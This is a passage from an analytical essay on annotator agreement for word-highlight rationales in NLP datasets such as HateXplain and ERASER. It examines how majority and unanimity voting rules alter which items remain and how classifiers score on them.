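The film reviews had only two annotators, so a majority could consist only of words that both had marked. On average, an annotator's highlight contained 98.9% of the majority's words, close to the 100% expected if the majority is just the overlap. Only 69% of an annotator's words were in the majority, so the token-F1 between the two annotators was at most about 0.69, rather than the published 0.80. That is still good agreement for long reviews.

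For three other datasets, members of the ERASER team highlighted a sample and compared their highlights with the existing ones. This is a fairer test because the new highlights did not influence the reference. Kappa was 0.62 for CoS-E (common-sense questions), 0.73 for MultiRC (reading-comprehension questions) and 0.85 for FEVER (claims to check against Wikipedia), though the FEVER figure comes from only 24 documents. The team members knew the project's goals, so they may have agreed with the existing highlights more than new crowd workers would.

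### Published values

Several more recent datasets have agreement figures for individual annotators. Muscato and colleagues give alphas for HateXplain and for HateBRXplain, which has about 7,000 Portuguese Instagram comments on Brazilian politicians. Brandl and Eberle had three people highlight 520 pieces of evidence for 104 claims about climate change from Climate-Fever. They also quote the agreement for RaFoLa, the articles about forced labour. *MFTCXplain* (2025) covers highlights of moral sentiment in Portuguese tweets.

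| Dataset | Task | What was compared | Annotators per text | Agreement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | Hate speech | Highlights | 2–3 | α 0.49 | Muscato and colleagues |
| HateXplain | Hate speech | Labels | 3 | α 0.42 | Muscato and colleagues |
| HateXplain | Hate speech | Labels | 3 | α 0.46 | Mathew and colleagues |
| HateBRXplain | Offensive comments | Highlights | 2 | α 0.62 | Muscato and colleagues |
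| HateBRXplain | Offensive comments | Labels | 2 | α 0.75 | Muscato and colleagues |
| Climate-Fever | Evidence for claims | Tokens in three classes | 3 | κ 0.36, macro-F1 0.57 | Brandl and Eberle |
| RaFoLa | Forced labour | Highlights | 2 | IoU 0.73 | Brandl and Eberle |
| MFTCXplain | Moral sentiment | Highlights | 2 | IoU 0.59, F1 0.69 | *MFTCXplain* |
| CoS-E | Common-sense questions | New highlights with existing ones | 2 | κ 0.62, token-F1 0.65 | DeYoung and colleagues |
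| BoolQ | Wikipedia questions | Highlights with their majority | 3 | κ 0.62, token-F1 0.62 | DeYoung and colleagues |

This table can't be used to rank the datasets, because the measures, text lengths and comparisons differ. For example, macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the classes, and in Climate-Fever one class is unmarked text. For A and B in the invented review, F1 is 0.40 for marked tokens and 0.80 for unmarked ones, so macro-F1 is 0.60. So the 0.57 for Climate-Fever can't be compared with the 0.65 for CoS-E.

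The low kappa for Climate-Fever also depends on whether annotators agreed about how the evidence relates to the claim. They marked text as supporting or refuting the claim and left irrelevant evidence blank. If two people mark the same words but one marks them as supporting and the other as refuting, each of those tokens counts as a disagreement. Such disagreements seem likely, since many of the claims are vague. One claim is that the polar bear population has been growing, with no mention of where or since when, and one of the pieces of evidence mentions bears but not polar bears.

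I would not conclude much from the contrast between HateXplain, where people appear to agree more on highlights than on labels, and HateBRXplain, where they appear to do the reverse. A highlight alpha measures agreement on two options for each token, while HateXplain's label alpha measures agreement on three options for each post. The two HateXplain figures also cover different posts, because posts labeled normal have no highlights. The two published label alphas, 0.42 and 0.46, may differ because the teams included different posts, but the reason is unclear.

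Agreement also depends on which annotators researchers keep. *ER-Test* (2022) describes a timing experiment in which researchers removed crowd workers who submitted empty or otherwise low-effort answers, and it credits this step for the high agreement that followed. On an overlap measure from Zaidan and Eisner, agreement between highlights was 0.78 when workers only explained the label and 0.66 when they also chose it. The second score may be lower because workers who chose different labels marked different words.

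### Whether people agree with themselves

Researchers often treat agreement between annotators as an upper limit for a model's score, and they tend to assume that each annotator would give the same answer again. If an annotator would mark different words a month later, some of her disagreement with other annotators is noise rather than a difference of opinion. Researchers can test this by giving annotators the same texts twice.

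Few papers report how consistent annotators are with themselves when they label the same item more than once. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that did. More than half of those were about machine translation. In most of the papers that gave the interval between repeats, annotators saw the items again in the same session, when they may have remembered their first answer.

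Abercrombie and colleagues then had crowd workers label 50 texts for each of four tasks twice, two weeks apart. On average, the sixteen people who completed both rounds repeated their own label 74.2% of the time, while two different people agreed 66.7% of the time.

| Task | Same person, two weeks apart | Two different people |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 74.4% | 68.3% |
| Sentiment | 69.2% | 63.6% |
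| Whether one sentence follows from another | 72.6% | 58.6% |
| Whether a word refers to something | 80.5% | 76.2% |

Most of the disagreement between people could thus arise because each person is inconsistent from one time to the next. But the team deliberately chose texts on which the original annotators had disagreed, so people are probably more consistent on ordinary texts. The sample was also small, at sixteen people, and some of them may not have been paying attention.

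The researchers hoped to use repeated labels to separate opinion from ambiguity, a sensible idea that their experiment did not support. They reasoned that if people disagree with each other but repeat their own answers, the text is probably a matter of opinion, and that if people also change their own answers, the text is probably ambiguous or difficult, or the work is careless. Two trained researchers sorted the texts into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward ones, but these categories did not predict the agreement rates. The two also had trouble agreeing on the categories.

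There is very little evidence about whether a person shown the same text twice highlights the same words. Brandl and Eberle checked this with only three repeated claims, too few for an estimate. The closest larger study may be one on word alignment, in which people match the words of a sentence with those of its translation. According to Abercrombie and colleagues, annotators in that study became steadily less consistent as the interval between attempts grew from a week to two weeks and then a month. Choosing words to highlight seems at least as open to judgement, so I expect people's highlights to be somewhat inconsistent too. Without a measurement, we can't tell how much of the disagreement in the table above comes from annotators being inconsistent with themselves.

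### Checking a machine's draft

Highlighting is slow, so researchers have started to let a language model mark the words and have people check the result. Agreement between people who check the same model-generated highlights is not comparable with agreement between people who start from unmarked text.

Mihaila's paper, for example, reports an alpha of 0.84 for highlights on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, and 0.64 on CoLA. According to the main text, two people independently annotated the test sets. The appendix specifies that they independently verified highlights generated by a language model, for 195 sentences from SST-2 and 51 from CoLA. *LIME-LLM* (2026) repeats the description and figures, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

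Suppose a model drafts the highlight "not", "good", "loud", "long" for the invented review. One checker accepts the draft and the other adds "very". Their alpha is 0.81, compared with 0.23 for people who worked from scratch on the same text, but the checkers have shown only that neither objected to the draft. They might have accepted a quite different draft just as readily, and their alpha would again have been high.

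A small study of e-SNLI suggests that shared guidance can greatly increase agreement between annotators. For *LiTEx* (2025), two annotators saw the label and a written explanation for 201 sentence pairs and highlighted the words that supported the explanation. Their highlights had an IoU of 0.89 with each other, but only 0.66 and 0.71 with the original e-SNLI highlights. They saw no draft highlights, but both worked from the same explanation.

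The explanation may not account for the whole gap. DeYoung and colleagues note that the original annotators had to follow special rules, such as marking words only in the second sentence of a neutral pair. The later annotators could apparently mark both sentences, which would lower the overlap for neutral pairs even if everyone had the same reason in mind.

Checking drafts can still be a good way to produce highlights cheaply. To find out whether the drafts influence the checkers, a team could have other people highlight a sample from scratch and compare the results. It could also give two checkers different drafts of the same text. If each checker's final highlights resemble the draft they were given more than they resemble the other checker's highlights, the drafts are strongly influencing the result.

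Mihaila's table of highlight agreement has a second problem. Its alpha of 0.46 for HateXplain, taken from the original paper, almost certainly measures agreement on labels. Mathew and colleagues report it directly after describing how three annotators' votes decide a post's label, and before they turn to the highlights. They also compare it with earlier hate-speech datasets, at least one of which had no highlights. The mistake makes little difference to the number, because Muscato and colleagues' figure for the highlights is 0.49. But Mihaila explains the 0.46 by suggesting that annotators focus on different cues in the text, and a figure for labels is not evidence of that.

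### Why no cut-off separates good from bad agreement

Researchers often interpret kappa with a scale by Landis and Koch. *Predicting student outcomes using digital logs of learning behaviors*, a review of education research, lists the scale's levels as slight (up to 0.20), fair (up to 0.40), moderate (up to 0.60), substantial (up to 0.80) and almost perfect (above 0.80). Brandl and Eberle use the scale for highlights.

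The highlights by A, B and C can fall into three of these bands, with fair agreement in the ten-token review (0.22), moderate agreement with 90 blank tokens added (0.42) and substantial agreement when each person is compared with the majority (0.64). Di Eugenio and Glass had already warned researchers who label language data, in *The Kappa Statistic*, that kappa depends on prevalence (how common each category is) and bias (how far annotators differ in how often they use each category).

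Bias is especially relevant to highlights because some people mark much more than others. B marked two words and C marked four. If B had marked "very long", which lies entirely within C's highlight, the two would not contradict each other, since B would just have stopped sooner. Their kappa would still be only 0.55, the highest possible for highlights of those lengths in a ten-token text, and their IoU of exactly 0.5 would miss the threshold. A low value can therefore mean that people had different reasons or different ideas of how much to mark.

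The agreement score also depends on the measure. For the same pairs of highlights, *MFTCXplain* reports an IoU of 0.59, an F1 of 0.69 and a BERTScore of 0.89. BERTScore uses a language model to compare the meaning of two texts, so highlights with different words can still score well. The labels for ranges of scores vary too. Mihaila calls 0.84 substantial and 0.64 moderate, each one level lower than on Landis and Koch's scale.

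A team can compare its agreement score with two reference points from its own data instead of a general cut-off. The lower one is the score expected if each annotator marked the same share of words at random. The upper one is the agreement between each annotator's first highlights and the ones they make when they mark the same texts again. In the invented review, random marking would give a token-F1 of about 0.3, so 0.43 is only modestly better than chance. If the three people repeated their own highlights with a token-F1 of 0.5, most of their disagreement would be inconsistency, while 0.9 would mean they had stable but different views of which words matter.

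## How votes on labels decide which items are kept and explained

Researchers can measure agreement between highlights only where people have highlighted something, and in many datasets that depends on a vote on the label. The vote can remove an item entirely, or keep it but leave out the explanations of annotators who chose a losing label. How often each happens depends on the voting rule and the numbers of classes and annotators, and simple arithmetic is enough to estimate it.

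*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) examined 591 publications that introduced text datasets. Teams that had to combine several labels into one usually took a majority vote, and a probabilistic model was reported for only three datasets.

Majority voting relies on the assumption that each item has one correct label and that disagreement is noise, as *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) explains. If that is true, a team loses nothing by discarding the minority's labels. Researchers increasingly question the assumption, according to *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), partly because people keep disagreeing on some tasks no matter how many more labels a team collects. A team can lose more when it also collects rationales, because the person in the minority may have a reason that nobody else would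 give.

### HateXplain from collection to highlights

The dataset card for HateXplain on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, describes most of the procedure. The team combined three earlier word lists into one lexicon and collected posts from Twitter and Gab. It removed reposts and duplicates, as well as posts with links, pictures or videos, since annotators might not have seen that material. In a pilot, 621 crowd workers each classified 20 posts, and the team kept 253 of the workers for the main task.

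Three workers then labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and two matching votes decided the label. The workers chose three different labels for 919 of the 20,148 posts. Mathew and colleagues excluded these posts, which left 19,229.

Only posts that a majority judged hateful or offensive went on to the highlighting step. The released file lists each worker's label with an ID, but the dataset card describes the highlights as a separate list of marked and unmarked tokens, without IDs.

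Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, counted how often the workers disagreed. Their figures for the test posts imply this breakdown:

| Votes | Test posts | Highlights requested? |
|---|---|---|
| Three normal | 504 | No |
| Two normal, one hateful or offensive | 278 | No |
| Two hateful or two offensive, one normal | 267 | Yes |
| Two hateful and one offensive, or the reverse | 405 | Yes |
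| Three hateful or three offensive | 470 | Yes |

Half of these posts have a dissenting vote, as do 48.7% of those in the much larger training set. The majority rule removed 4.6% of all HateXplain posts, whereas a unanimity rule would have removed about 51%. The unanimity rule would also have kept only 470 of the 1,142 test posts that went on to highlighting.

Because the file includes the individual labels, anyone can apply the stricter rule later. They can't switch to a looser rule, because that would require highlights the team never requested.

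### Reasons that nobody recorded

In 278 of the test posts, about one in seven, one worker saw something hateful or offensive and the other two did not. If the rest of the dataset is similar, there are roughly 2,800 such posts. That worker may have clicked the wrong button, or may have recognised a coded insult that the others missed. A highlight would often help tell these cases apart, but workers weren't asked for one.

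Muhumuza and colleagues cite research arguing that the majority can be systematically wrong when few annotators belong to the group a post targets. The missing reason could then be the most informative one. HateXplain has no demographic information about its annotators, so nobody can check how often this happened there.

In another 267 test posts, the lone worker chose normal. Highlights capture this kind of dissent poorly, even when a team asks for them, because someone who finds a post harmless has no hateful words to mark. She might think the writer is quoting someone or using a reclaimed slur, which she could explain in a sentence of free text.

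HateXplain includes highlights for posts where workers disagreed only about whether the post was hateful or offensive. Muscato and colleagues show one such post, which attacks supporters of illegal immigration and Islamic refugees. The two workers listed as choosing hateful both marked "illegal". The worker listed as choosing offensive did not, but marked "idiot", "culture" and "refugees", which neither of the others did. That worker may have read the post mainly as an insult to political opponents.

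A word can enter the majority's rationale for a label because of a worker who chose a different label. In this post, "liberal" was highlighted by one of the two workers who chose hateful and by the worker who chose offensive. If all three workers' highlights count, the word has two votes out of three and enters the rationale for hateful. If only the highlights from workers who chose hateful count, the word has one vote out of two and is left out.

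Muhumuza and colleagues compared workers' highlights on posts where the only disagreement was whether the post was hateful or offensive. The mean IoU was 0.586 for pairs of workers who chose different labels and 0.568 for pairs who chose the same label, and the difference was not statistically significant. Some pairs marked exactly the same words and still chose different labels. The researchers take this as evidence that workers saw the same content but disagreed about when offensive content becomes hateful.

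That seems plausible, but the comparison depends on matching each highlight to the right label. If the two lists are not always in the same order, some pairs will be in the wrong group, which would make the two averages more alike regardless of what the workers thought. Exact matches are also weaker evidence in short posts where one slur is the obvious thing to mark.

Yelp-HAT keeps every annotator's reasons, which shows how different the minority's can be. Sen and colleagues describe a review that one annotator labelled negative, one positive and one neither. The reviewer calls the appetizers "meh" but tells anyone who wants a quick meal to "go for it.. otherwise look elsewhere". The annotator who chose positive highlighted "go for it", and the one who chose negative highlighted "otherwise look elsewhere". If the team had asked for highlights only for the winning label, this review would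 have had none, because each label got one vote. Sen and colleagues say that mixed reviews like this one are the main source of disagreement about the labels.

### What a majority vote removes

Suppose three annotators, drawn at random from a large population, label an item independently. With two classes, at least two of the three must choose the same one, so every item gets a majority label and none is removed, even if the population as a whole would split evenly on it.

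*SessionIntentBench* (2025) is a set of questions about what online shoppers are trying to do. Three annotators answered 14,000 questions in each of four tasks, and the team reduced their answers to two classes. Every question received a final label, although the annotators split two to one on 28% to 66% of the questions, depending on the task. Coin tosses would split two to one 75% of the time, which is not far from the rate in the most disputed task.

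With three classes, an item can end up without a majority. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the shares of the population that would choose each class, so that *a* + *b* + *c* = 1. The chance that the first annotator chooses class one, the second class two and the third class three is *abc*. The same three labels can occur in six different orders, which gives

P(no majority) = 6*abc*.

The chance that three annotators choose three different labels is highest, at 6/27 or 22%, when each label would be chosen by a third of people. If nobody would choose one of the labels, the chance is 0. An item that divides people evenly between hateful and offensive, with nobody choosing normal, therefore always gets a majority.

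| Population's votes (hateful / offensive / normal) | No majority | Two to one | Unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% / 4% / 1% | 0% | 14% | 86% |
| 50% / 50% / 0% | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| 45% / 45% / 10% | 12% | 70% | 18% |
| 33% / 33% / 33% | 22% | 67% | 11% |

The number of posts without a majority is thus a poor estimate of how many are ambiguous. Suppose that all 919 discarded HateXplain posts came from a group on which the population of workers was evenly divided among the three classes. That group would contain about 4,100 posts. Some 3,200 of them would still be in the dataset, and another three workers might well have produced a different label for each.

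The outcome also depends on how finely the team divides the classes. Each of the 919 posts received one vote for hateful, one for offensive and one for normal, so two of three workers found it harmful. If workers had been asked only whether a post was harmful, all of these posts would have had a majority, and the 405 test posts with votes only for hateful and offensive would have been unanimous. This assumes that workers would have judged the posts the same way under the simpler question, which may not be quite true.

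With an even number of annotators, ties are possible in two classes as well. In *Empirical Analysis of Aggregation Methods for Collective Annotation*, Qing, Endriss and colleagues used 800 pairs of texts. Ten workers had judged, for each pair, whether one text followed from the other. The researchers applied the plurality rule, which chooses the most common label even if it has less than half of the votes, and marked the 65 ties as undecided. Even if all ten workers had tossed coins, only about a quarter of the items would have tied, so here too most ambiguous items would have received a label.

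Ties need not be discarded items, however. Qing and colleagues also tried giving more weight to workers who usually agreed with the majority. For two classes, a worker who agrees with it at a rate *r* has the weight

log(*r* / (1 − *r*)).

This left no ties and raised agreement with the expert labels from 85.6% to 93.3%. More than half of the plurality rule's errors had been ties, which the researchers counted as wrong, so some of the gain came simply from choosing a label for tied items.

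Weighting votes can leave the winning label with fewer rationales than the losing one. A worker who agrees with the majority 90% of the time has more than five times the weight of one who agrees 60% of the time, and so can outvote five such workers. The winning label could then have only one highlight supporting it, while the losing label has five.

### What a unanimity rule removes

Now suppose again that there are two classes, and that a share *p* of the population would choose one of them. All three annotators choose that class with probability *p*³ and the other with probability (1 − *p*)³. Adding these and simplifying gives

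P(unanimous) = *p*³ + (1 − *p*)³ = 1 − 3*p*(1 − *p*).

The chance that all three annotators choose the same label is 86% for a clear item with *p* = 0.95. It is 25% for an item that divides people evenly, because the second and third annotators each have a one-in-two chance of matching the first.

In *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, Beigman Klebanov and Beigman used a similar model to estimate how many hard items remain among those on which annotators agree. They divided items into easy and hard ones, and assumed that annotators label the hard ones by tossing a coin. Annotators will sometimes agree on a hard item by chance, so agreement does not prove that an item was easy.

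To see how much this matters, take 1,000 items, of which 700 are clear (*p* = 0.95) and 300 are ambiguous (*p* = 0.5). The expected counts are:

| | Clear | Ambiguous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the vote | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Unanimous | 600 | 75 | 675 |
| Two to one | 100 | 225 | 325 |

The majority rule keeps all 1,000 items. It gives more than 99% of the clear ones the label that most of the population would choose. Ambiguous items have no such label, but the rule still labels them, which makes them look as settled as the clear ones.

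The unanimity rule keeps about 68% of the items and lowers the share of ambiguous items from 30% to 11%. But nearly a third of the items it removes, 100 in all, are clear ones where one person probably misread the text or had an unusual view.

The items that survive also produce more agreement. Two new annotators would choose the same label with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is 90.5% for clear items and 50% for ambiguous ones. Across the original 1,000 items, expected agreement is

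0.7 × 0.905 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 78%.

Agreement is 86% on the 675 items that remain. It rose only because the team removed items on which people tend to disagree, not because the annotators became more careful or the instructions became clearer.

The 75 ambiguous items that pass the filter are hard to use for reference rationales because each comes with three people's reasons for one label and none for the other, although half of the population would have chosen the other. The recorded votes don't distinguish these items from the clear ones.

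More annotators would help remove ambiguous items. With five, the rule would keep an ambiguous item only 1 time in 16, and ambiguous items would make up about 3% of those kept. But it would keep only 56% of the pool and remove over a fifth of the clear items. In *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023) collected six annotations per item and found full label agreement on 32% to 58% of items, depending on the dataset.

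The share of people who agree on a label varies from item to item. If 70% of people would choose one of two labels, the chance that three annotators vote unanimously is 37%, not much above the 25% for an even split. If 80% would choose it, the chance is 52%. A unanimity rule therefore removes many items on which most people agree, along with those on which they are divided.

The formulas hold whether each annotator is undecided or the population is split into two camps with firm views. They do not hold if annotators influence one another, for example by discussing difficult items before they vote.

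Whether to require unanimity depends on the purpose. *SQuARe* (2023) describes a collection of sensitive questions and possible responses. The team wanted examples that were hard for a classifier but easy for people. The classifier's uncertainty was closely related to disagreement among annotators, so the team used only responses that all annotators had labelled alike. Requiring unanimity was sensible for that purpose, but it would be a poor way to study how people explain difficult cases, because few of those cases would remain.

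### Filters before the first vote

Researchers also remove some texts before anyone votes on them, often because they expect the texts to have no clear label. To compare neural networks with people, Sen and colleagues treated Yelp reviews with one or two stars as negative and those with four or five as positive. They left out three-star reviews because these might not express a clear sentiment. Even among the remaining test reviews, people's labels matched the stars only 94% to 96% of the time. A star rating is one person's judgement, and a reviewer can give four stars while writing mostly about what went wrong.

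Jakobsen and colleagues left out texts with a neutral label because they considered rationales for such texts "ill-defined". This removed about a third of one source, a set of 400 film-review sentences of which 263 were positive or negative. It is hard to say which words make a bland sentence neutral, but such a filter can also remove balanced reviews, which may contain good reasons for both the positive and the negative label.

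The researchers still let annotators answer neutral, because they did not want to make people justify a sentiment they did not see.

HateXplain's lexicon also affected which texts were chosen, because a search for known terms can miss hateful posts that use none of them. In those posts, the reasons for the label may be the hardest to highlight. If many of the selected posts contain an obvious slur, a method that marks only slurs could match the highlights well but be of little use on other hateful posts.

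Some filters remove annotators instead of texts. The HateXplain pilot selected workers who could classify posts accurately, and about 41% of the 621 workers passed. This probably excluded many careless workers, but it may also have excluded careful ones who drew the line between offensive and hateful differently from the research team. If so, the later votes would show less disagreement than there was among the original group.

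*DynaSent* (2020), which describes a sentiment dataset, reports removing workers who disagreed with the majority more than 80% of the time and collecting new labels for their texts. This threshold is very lenient, because a person who clicked at random among three classes would disagree with the majority only about two-thirds of the time and would usually be kept. The team believed that this process improved the labels, but acknowledged that it did not know why workers disagreed and that removing them could introduce bias.

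*SessionIntentBench* checked for workers who chose the same answer almost regardless of the question. This does not penalise anyone for holding a minority view on an item, although a careful worker could look suspicious if most items really had the same answer. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) recommends other checks that do not depend on agreement with others, such as qualification rounds or giving people the same item twice. It also advises teams to document how they filtered annotators and why they discarded any data. A later user needs both to judge whether a high agreement score comes from clear texts or from the choice of annotators.

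Other teams take the labels from an earlier dataset, so the annotators who highlight words don't vote on labels. In *X-MuTeST* (Rehman, Kasu and colleagues, 2026), three annotators per language highlighted words in Hindi, Telugu and English social media texts that were already labelled hate or non-hate. The procedure set every word to unmarked in the non-hate texts, which made up 8,906 of the 16,830 texts (53%), so an annotator who found one of them hateful could not record why.

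These blank highlights differ from the missing ones in HateXplain. When a highlight is missing, researchers have nothing to compare with a model's explanation and must leave the post out. A blank highlight means that no word counts as a reason, so a method that marks any word gets a token-F1 of 0 on that text. The method scores 0 even if the model labels the text non-hate and the marked words, such as a friendly greeting, influenced that decision.

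Rehman and colleagues initially found agreement of 61% to 80%. They then gave the annotators more guidance and had them annotate the data again, and overall kappa was between 0.81 and 0.85. The extra guidance may have cleared up misunderstandings, but it may also have taught people to mark what the team expected. If the calculation included the non-hate texts, the procedure also guaranteed perfect agreement on more than half of the data.

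## What label filtering does to the remaining sample

People disagree more about some classes and topics than others, so a label filter changes what a dataset contains and how difficult it is, as well as making it smaller. Most measurements of these effects come from studies of hate speech and other offensive language.

### Which classes and topics remain

Muhumuza and colleagues counted how often the three HateXplain workers disagreed about the posts in each class. In the test set, at least one worker dissented on 67.9% of the posts with the majority label offensive, 50.5% of the hateful posts and 35.5% of the normal ones. Their counts show how a unanimity rule would change the mix:

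| Majority label | All test posts | Unanimous posts only |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive | 548 (28%) | 176 (18%) |
| Hateful | 594 (31%) | 294 (30%) |
| Normal | 782 (41%) | 504 (52%) |

Offensive posts probably cause the most disagreement because the class lies between normal and hateful. A worker who finds such a post slightly worse than the others do will choose hateful, and one who finds it milder will choose normal. The filter would also reduce the share of offensive posts in the sample used to score explanations, from 48% to 37%. That sample contains only hateful and offensive posts because normal ones have no highlights.

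In 42.6% of the 950 disputed test posts, the workers chose only the labels hateful and offensive. Muhumuza and colleagues describe this as a concentration of disagreement at the boundary between the two classes. The share is higher than the 33% expected if disputes were spread evenly over the three possible pairs of labels, but most disputes still involve the label normal. The significance test reported next to the 42.6% compares the disagreement rates of the three classes and does not test this share.

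These figures also leave out the most disputed posts. Mathew and colleagues removed the 919 posts with three different labels, and the study's 15,383 training posts are 80% of the remainder.

Filtering by agreement can also change the mix of topics in the sample. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) reports an average disagreement score of 0.50 for hateful posts and 0.13 for the rest. The score was 0.30 for posts that mention a social group and 0.13 for posts that don't. Filtering that dataset by agreement would remove a disproportionate number of hateful posts and of posts about social groups. Among hateful posts, however, annotators agreed more when the post mentioned a group. The remaining hateful posts would therefore be more likely to name their target. If annotators highlight the name, an explanation method could score well on these posts by marking little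 else.

The effect is not always large. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), the team started with 8,800 questions about responsibility and blame and removed the 1,161 (13%) that two experts had labelled differently. When the team compared the sample before and after, its broad composition was similar but the label frequencies had changed. Few teams publish such a comparison, although it takes little work once the labels exist.

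### Higher scores for the same classifier

Muhumuza and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model that researchers often use for classification, on HateXplain's majority labels. It gave the majority label for 80.1% of the unanimous test posts and 57.9% of the disputed ones. If *s* is the share of unanimous posts in a test set, its expected accuracy is

accuracy = 0.801*s* + 0.579(1 − *s*).

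With about half of the HateXplain test posts labeled unanimously, the classifier scores 69%. The same classifier would score 75% if three-quarters of the posts were unanimous, and 80% if a filter kept only unanimous posts.

The low score on disputed posts is partly due to the labels. If the population is evenly divided between two labels, the majority of three votes is as arbitrary as a coin toss, and no classifier can expect to match more than half of such labels. The researchers also report that 29% of the predictions on disputed posts matched a label that a minority of the workers had chosen. Together with the 58% that matched the majority, this suggests that only about 13% of the predictions were labels that none of the three workers had chosen. (The paper's text says that roughly 70% matched the majority, which can't be right if accuracy was 57.9%.)

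The unanimous and disputed posts also contain different mixes of classes, which could explain some of the gap. Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues had already run a more controlled test in *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021). They collected five judgements on each of 10,753 English tweets about Covid-19, the US election and Black Lives Matter. To limit careless work, they hid a tweet with a known answer in every group of five and removed workers who got fewer than 70% of these right. They then balanced their samples by topic, class and level of agreement.

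A classifier trained on tweets with at least four matching votes had an F1 score of 0.860 on unanimous test tweets, the only ones a unanimity filter keeps. It scored 0.768 on tweets with a four-to-one vote and 0.574 on tweets with a three-to-two vote. Guessing would score about 0.5 with two classes of equal size, so the classifier was hardly better than chance on the most disputed tweets.

The same team examined Offenseval, a competition in which most systems had F1 scores above 0.90. They collected five new judgements for each of 1,173 test tweets. The judgements were unanimous for 76% of the tweets and split three to two for 10%. On average, the systems scored 0.915 on the unanimous tweets, 0.817 on the four-to-one tweets and 0.656 on the three-to-two tweets.

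The competition's high scores therefore depended on a test set with few disputed tweets. The organisers did not necessarily choose easy ones, though. Leonardelli and colleagues estimated that annotators would agree unanimously on 69% of the 400,000 tweets originally collected and split three to two on 12%, which is close to the Offenseval mix. The estimate is rough, because it relies on classifiers whose agreement with one another correlated only moderately with agreement among people (*r* = 0.51). If it is about right, a score above 0.90 fairly describes how a system handles ordinary tweets but is a poor guide to how it handles contested ones.

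*Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments* (2026) reports the same pattern for a different task. All three annotators agreed on 48.5% of the judgements, and every model did better on the subset with confident labels than on the full data.

When a paper reports only the filtered score, readers can still calculate a lower limit for accuracy on the full sample. In *What are They Thinking?* (2026), four annotators marked whether texts expressed ambition or envy. The team kept texts on which all four agreed, or three agreed and the fourth called the text borderline. This left 360 of 397 texts for ambition and 471 of 500 for envy, on which a classifier was 98% and 93% accurate. If it had been wrong about every removed text, its accuracy would have been 89% for ambition and 88% for envy. If it had been right about half of them, the figures would have been 94% and 91%. The filter removed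 few texts, so it can't have raised accuracy much. A unanimity rule that removes half of a dataset could raise it far more.

These studies score predicted labels, not explanations. Overlap with human highlights is likely also higher on unanimous items, because a classifier that gives a different label from the annotators probably relied on different words, but none of the studies measured this.

### Training on the disagreement instead

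A team can keep disputed items and train a classifier on all the votes. Muhumuza and colleagues tried this in two ways. A soft-label model learned to predict the distribution of votes, so a post with two votes for hateful and one for offensive counted as 67% hateful and 33% offensive. A per-annotator model, which follows *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021), had a shared base and a separate output for each of the 106 workers who had labelled at least 50 training posts. To label a new post, it averaged all 106 predictions.

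| Share of majority labels predicted | Majority-label model | Soft-label model | Per-annotator model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All test posts | 69.1% | 69.1% | 68.8% |
| Unanimous posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Disputed posts labelled hateful | 74.3% | 73.0% | 76.0% |
| Disputed posts labelled offensive | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |

Neither alternative improved accuracy on disputed posts, and the per-annotator model did much worse on those labelled offensive. That model was slightly less accurate than the other two on the full test set, but more accurate than both by over two points on the unanimous posts. Someone who filtered out the disputed posts before testing would therefore choose the model with the lowest overall accuracy on them.

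Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that changes to training can't repair the damage and that teams need to change how they collect labels, for example by using a scale of harm from 1 to 5. The recommendation may be sound, but this experiment only weakly supports it. The researchers scored all three models against the majority label, which the soft-label model was not trained to reproduce. Even if it had predicted the vote shares perfectly, the scoring would not have rewarded it for predicting that a third of the workers disagreed. The researchers also acknowledge that averaging the 106 outputs merges the individual views again, so minority views can disappear.

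The models did differ in confidence. When they were wrong about posts with votes only for hateful and offensive, the majority-label model gave its answer an average probability of 0.71, compared with 0.65 for the soft-label model and 0.50 for the per-annotator model. Lower confidence is appropriate for these posts, but the per-annotator model averages 106 outputs, which tends to lower confidence on all posts. Showing that a model is less confident when it is likely to be wrong would also require its confidence when it was right.

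### Classes that lose the vote

A majority vote can change the mix of classes without removing any items. Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices*, studied this in two datasets of sexist posts. One, EDOS, has 20,000 posts with three annotators each and divides sexism into eleven types. The researchers compared the majority label with the label the fewest annotators chose.

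Five of the subtler or rarer types, including threats, backhanded compliments and condescending advice, made up 10.9% of the majority labels and 26.1% of the minority labels. In one post, the writer called a named activist an insulting name and wanted her locked up for a long time. The majority labelled the post as slurs and insults, while the minority labelled it as support for mistreating an individual woman. Both labels fit, but annotators could choose only one, and the researchers found that most people chose the one that was easier to recognise. If a team asked only the majority for reasons, the highlights would cover the insult and probably miss the call for punishment.

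The gap between 10.9% and 26.1% overstates what the majority vote loses, because careless votes also increase the share of rare types. An annotator who picked one of the eleven types at random would choose one of these five 45% of the time, so even a modest number of random clicks among the minority votes would raise their share. Another table in the paper, for test data, has much smaller gaps for some of the same types, such as 2.8% versus 3.9% for support for mistreating individual women.

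An expert examined 100 disputed posts from each dataset to estimate how much of the disagreement was noise. The expert found a reasonable justification for the disagreement in 76% of the EDOS posts and 69% of the posts from the other dataset. These figures may be somewhat high, since someone who looks for a justification will often find one. Even at face value, they leave 24% and 31% of the disagreements as mistakes.

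Classifiers can exaggerate the difference between voting rules. In the second dataset, 31.5% of the test posts were sexist according to the majority labels and 34.3% according to the minority labels. The language model RoBERTa labelled 28.3% of posts as sexist after training on the majority labels and 48.6% after training on the minority labels. There was no such clear effect in EDOS, perhaps because some types had too few examples for a model to learn them.

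### Reasons to filter anyway

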